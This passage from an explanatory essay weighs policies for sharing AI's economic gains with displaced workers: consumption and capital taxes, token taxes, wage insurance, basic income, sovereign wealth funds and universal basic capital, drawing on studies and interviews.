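They favour consumption taxes because these tax spending from every source, including wealth, without reducing the reward for saving. Suppose a saver can spend 100 now or invest it at 5% a year and have 432 in 30 years. A constant consumption tax of 37.5%, roughly the rate that could replace all American taxes, lets her buy goods worth 73 now or 314 later. Waiting still multiplies her purchases by 4.3. A 40% tax on investment returns would leave her with 3% a year, so waiting would multiply them by only 2.4. She would have less reason to save, and the economy would build fewer machines.

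Korinek and Lockwood prove that replacing a tax on ordinary investment returns with a consumption tax can make everyone better off. But the proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their earning power relative to others never changes. Neither assumption holds for displaced workers. If practical limits keep consumption taxes too low to share the gains, they accept some taxation of investment returns, even though it reduces output.

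Many proposed AI taxes can fall on either consumption or production. AI companies charge for tokens, the small units of text that their models process. A token tax is a consumption tax when someone chats with an AI system at home, but it raises the cost of production when a translation agency uses one. The production efficiency theorem gives a reason to avoid taxing production, so Korinek and Lockwood would collect the token tax through value-added tax, which refunds businesses for the tax on what they buy. They would mostly avoid taxes on robots and computing hardware while people remain the main consumers.

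Taxes on rents avoid this problem because a rent is income beyond what an owner needs to keep supplying something. A government could tax income from land, radio spectrum or monopoly power at a high rate without discouraging production. But it is hard to tell a rent from the return investors required for taking a risk, as with AI companies' profits.

Consumption taxes could also eventually raise little revenue if AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital directly. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less for later. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%.

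### Wage insurance and basic income

A government could use the money for wage insurance, which pays workers part of the difference between their old pay and a lower wage in a new job. A translator whose pay falls from 100 a day to 60 might receive 20 a day for two years. She has to work to collect it, so it encourages her to find a job quickly, although it also gives her less reason to hold out for a better-paid one. It partly replaces insurance that private companies don't sell, and it pays her in the early years, when she is most likely to need a loan.

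The United States ran a wage insurance scheme for workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the scheme paid for itself. This is good evidence for older workers on modest pay, but it doesn't cover people whose new jobs paid over $50,000, because the scheme excluded them. Wage insurance also does nothing for someone who can't find a job.

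A basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work. The payment doesn't reduce the reward for an extra hour of work, but the taxes that finance it may. People with more money may also choose more free time. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports an experiment in the United States that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced labour force participation by about 2 percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week.

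The experiment can't show how people would respond to a permanent payment, or to the taxes needed to fund it. Giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national income. A basic income mainly addresses poverty, which can persist even in a perfectly efficient market. It also provides some insurance against job loss, but most of the money goes to people who have not lost a job.

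A negative income tax is a cheaper alternative that pays the full amount to people with no income and reduces the payment as they earn. The reduction works like an extra tax on low earnings, so it weakens the incentive to take a job. In the interview with Patel, Imas saw a negative income tax as insurance that would start on the day it became law. But he worried that under either scheme, people who could no longer earn a living would depend on whoever was in power to keep paying them.

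### Public funds and private shares

A sovereign wealth fund owns shares and other assets on behalf of a country or state. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in one since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually $1,000 to $2,000 in recent decades. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, found that the dividend did not reduce total employment, though it raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend is too small to live on, so the finding is weak evidence about payments large enough to replace a wage.

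Imas argues that such a fund would maintain people's spending without discouraging investment, which a tax on AI companies might do. Whether the fund discourages investment depends on how the government pays for the shares. Trammell told Patel that the government would probably do best to raise money through a broad tax, such as one on consumption, and buy shares at the market price. If it simply took the shares of one successful company, investors would hesitate to finance the next one.

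A fund also insures against a fall in the labour share. Suppose output is 100 and labour's share drops from 60% to 40%. A 30% tax on wages then raises 12 instead of 18, but a fund that owns 30% of all capital earns 18 instead of 12, which makes up the lost tax revenue. Few workers have enough money to invest to protect themselves this way.

Countries without an AI industry can use the same method. Trammell urged them to start buying shares now, either through a fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. Patel worried that much of the gain would go to private companies closed to ordinary investors, but Trammell expected the leading AI developers to go public soon.

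Universal basic capital gives the shares to individuals. Imas thinks this would make people less dependent on politicians, because shareholders have property rights that recipients of benefits lack. Alaska's experience supports the distinction, since the governor halved the dividend in 2016 when the state was short of money. But shares take years to produce a useful income, and someone has to choose them. Patel gave the example of a portfolio of Anthropic shares that become worthless because an unknown robotics company takes over the market.

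A grant of shares spreads ownership permanently only if people can afford to keep the shares rather than sell them. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply, while a few buyers gained control of valuable companies. This was an unusually harsh test because Russian shareholders had little legal protection.

The United States took a small step in this direction with a 2025 law that provides $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Families could begin adding money in July 2026. If the investment grows by 5% a year after inflation, the initial $1,000 will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) went further, proposing a public wealth fund with a stake for every citizen and more reliance on taxes on capital. An AI company has a financial interest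 in how such proposals are designed, because a tax on its profits would cost it money, while a fund that bought its shares at the market price would not.

### The messy middle

Generous payments are easiest to imagine in a world where machines produce almost everything. Molly Kinder, in *The messy middle*, is more concerned about the years or decades before that. She expects AI to displace many well-paid office workers while society still needs people to clean hospitals, build houses and care for the elderly. She doubts, for example, that machines will soon replace most of an airport's baggage handlers, cooks, cleaners and gate agents.

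Kinder argues that a universal payment can't work in these conditions. A payment large enough to replace a consultant's six-figure salary would leave hospital cleaners with little reason to work, unless their wages rose enormously. A smaller payment would leave the consultant almost as badly off as before. She mentions a former government official who earned about $200,000 and whose most realistic option was to retrain as a teacher, earning about $80,000. Kinder concludes that help must go specifically to displaced people, and that this is very difficult to do well.

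Patel raised a related worry with Trammell and Imas, that AI might displace many people without saving enough to compensate them. As in the translator example, the saving is smaller than a worker's loss when AI costs less than her wage but more than her next-best job would pay.

Trammell thinks this range is narrow because he expects AI that can do so many jobs to also make the economy grow fast. He added that machines this productive would bring high interest rates or rapidly falling prices, so even small savings would soon buy a lot. Patel found this persuasive, partly because he expects that AI able to replace every software engineer could also do many other office jobs.

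The reply depends on automation leading to new output. If a displaced worker never finds another job and AI only does her old one, the saving from replacing her is always smaller than her lost pay, because the AI costs money. Compensation becomes easy only if AI also produces things that nobody could afford before, or if she does something else of value. The argument about savings doesn't help the many people who have no savings. Trammell himself thinks the range could be wider for poor countries, which own little of the world's capital.

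Trammell answers Patel's worry better than Kinder's. Even if AI saved an enormous amount, hospitals would still need cleaners, and a universal payment of $200,000 would make them hard to hire. Wage insurance could instead compensate only people whose pay has fallen. Payments could be based on their old and new earnings, which tax records already show, so no one would have to prove that AI caused the loss. The payments would have to be much larger than those in the American scheme, since $10,000 over two years is little help to someone whose pay has fallen by $120,000 a year. But payments that large would provoke the voter resentment that Patel warned about.

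### Knowledge, borders and politics

A government needs less information for some of these policies than for others. To send everyone the same payment, it only needs to know who lives in the country. To set a robot tax, it needs to know how robots affect wages, and good estimates arrive years after firms have bought the robots. Costinot and Werning's formula reduces how much information officials need, but AI has no estimates comparable to those for robots. Officials would also struggle to tell AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. Since even a well-chosen robot tax adds little to a good income tax in these models, the case for setting one by guesswork is weak.

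Firms and rich people can also move. If a country taxes data centres, companies may build them elsewhere and sell the same services from abroad. Taxes on consumption and land are harder to avoid than taxes on wealth and profits, because consumption is taxed where the customer lives and land cannot be moved. Kinder cites a New York Times report that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, moved to Nevada and put tens of millions of dollars into fighting a proposed Californian tax on billionaires. Governments can limit tax competition by agreeing on minimum rates, but such agreements are fragile. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to tax large companies' profits at 15% or more, and in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules.

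Governments can fail by taxing too much or compensating too little. Patel warned that a 0.5% wealth tax might not stay that low, since income tax also began at low rates and now takes around 40% of the highest American incomes, or over 50% in some states. If investors expect the rate to rise, they may invest less even while it is low.

Kinder's history of American manufacturing shows the opposite failure. She estimates that the country lost about 8 million factory jobs over three decades, partly to machines and partly to trade, while the economy added more than five times as many jobs elsewhere. Consumers gained from cheaper goods, and living standards rose nationally. The winners could probably have compensated the losers but mostly didn't, and Kinder links the losses to addiction, broken families and the rise of populism.

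She expects displaced professionals to organise faster than factory workers did, because they vote more and have better access to politicians. They might win generous support, or they might help elect governments that restrict trade and AI. Failing to share the gains from automation could therefore also make those gains smaller.
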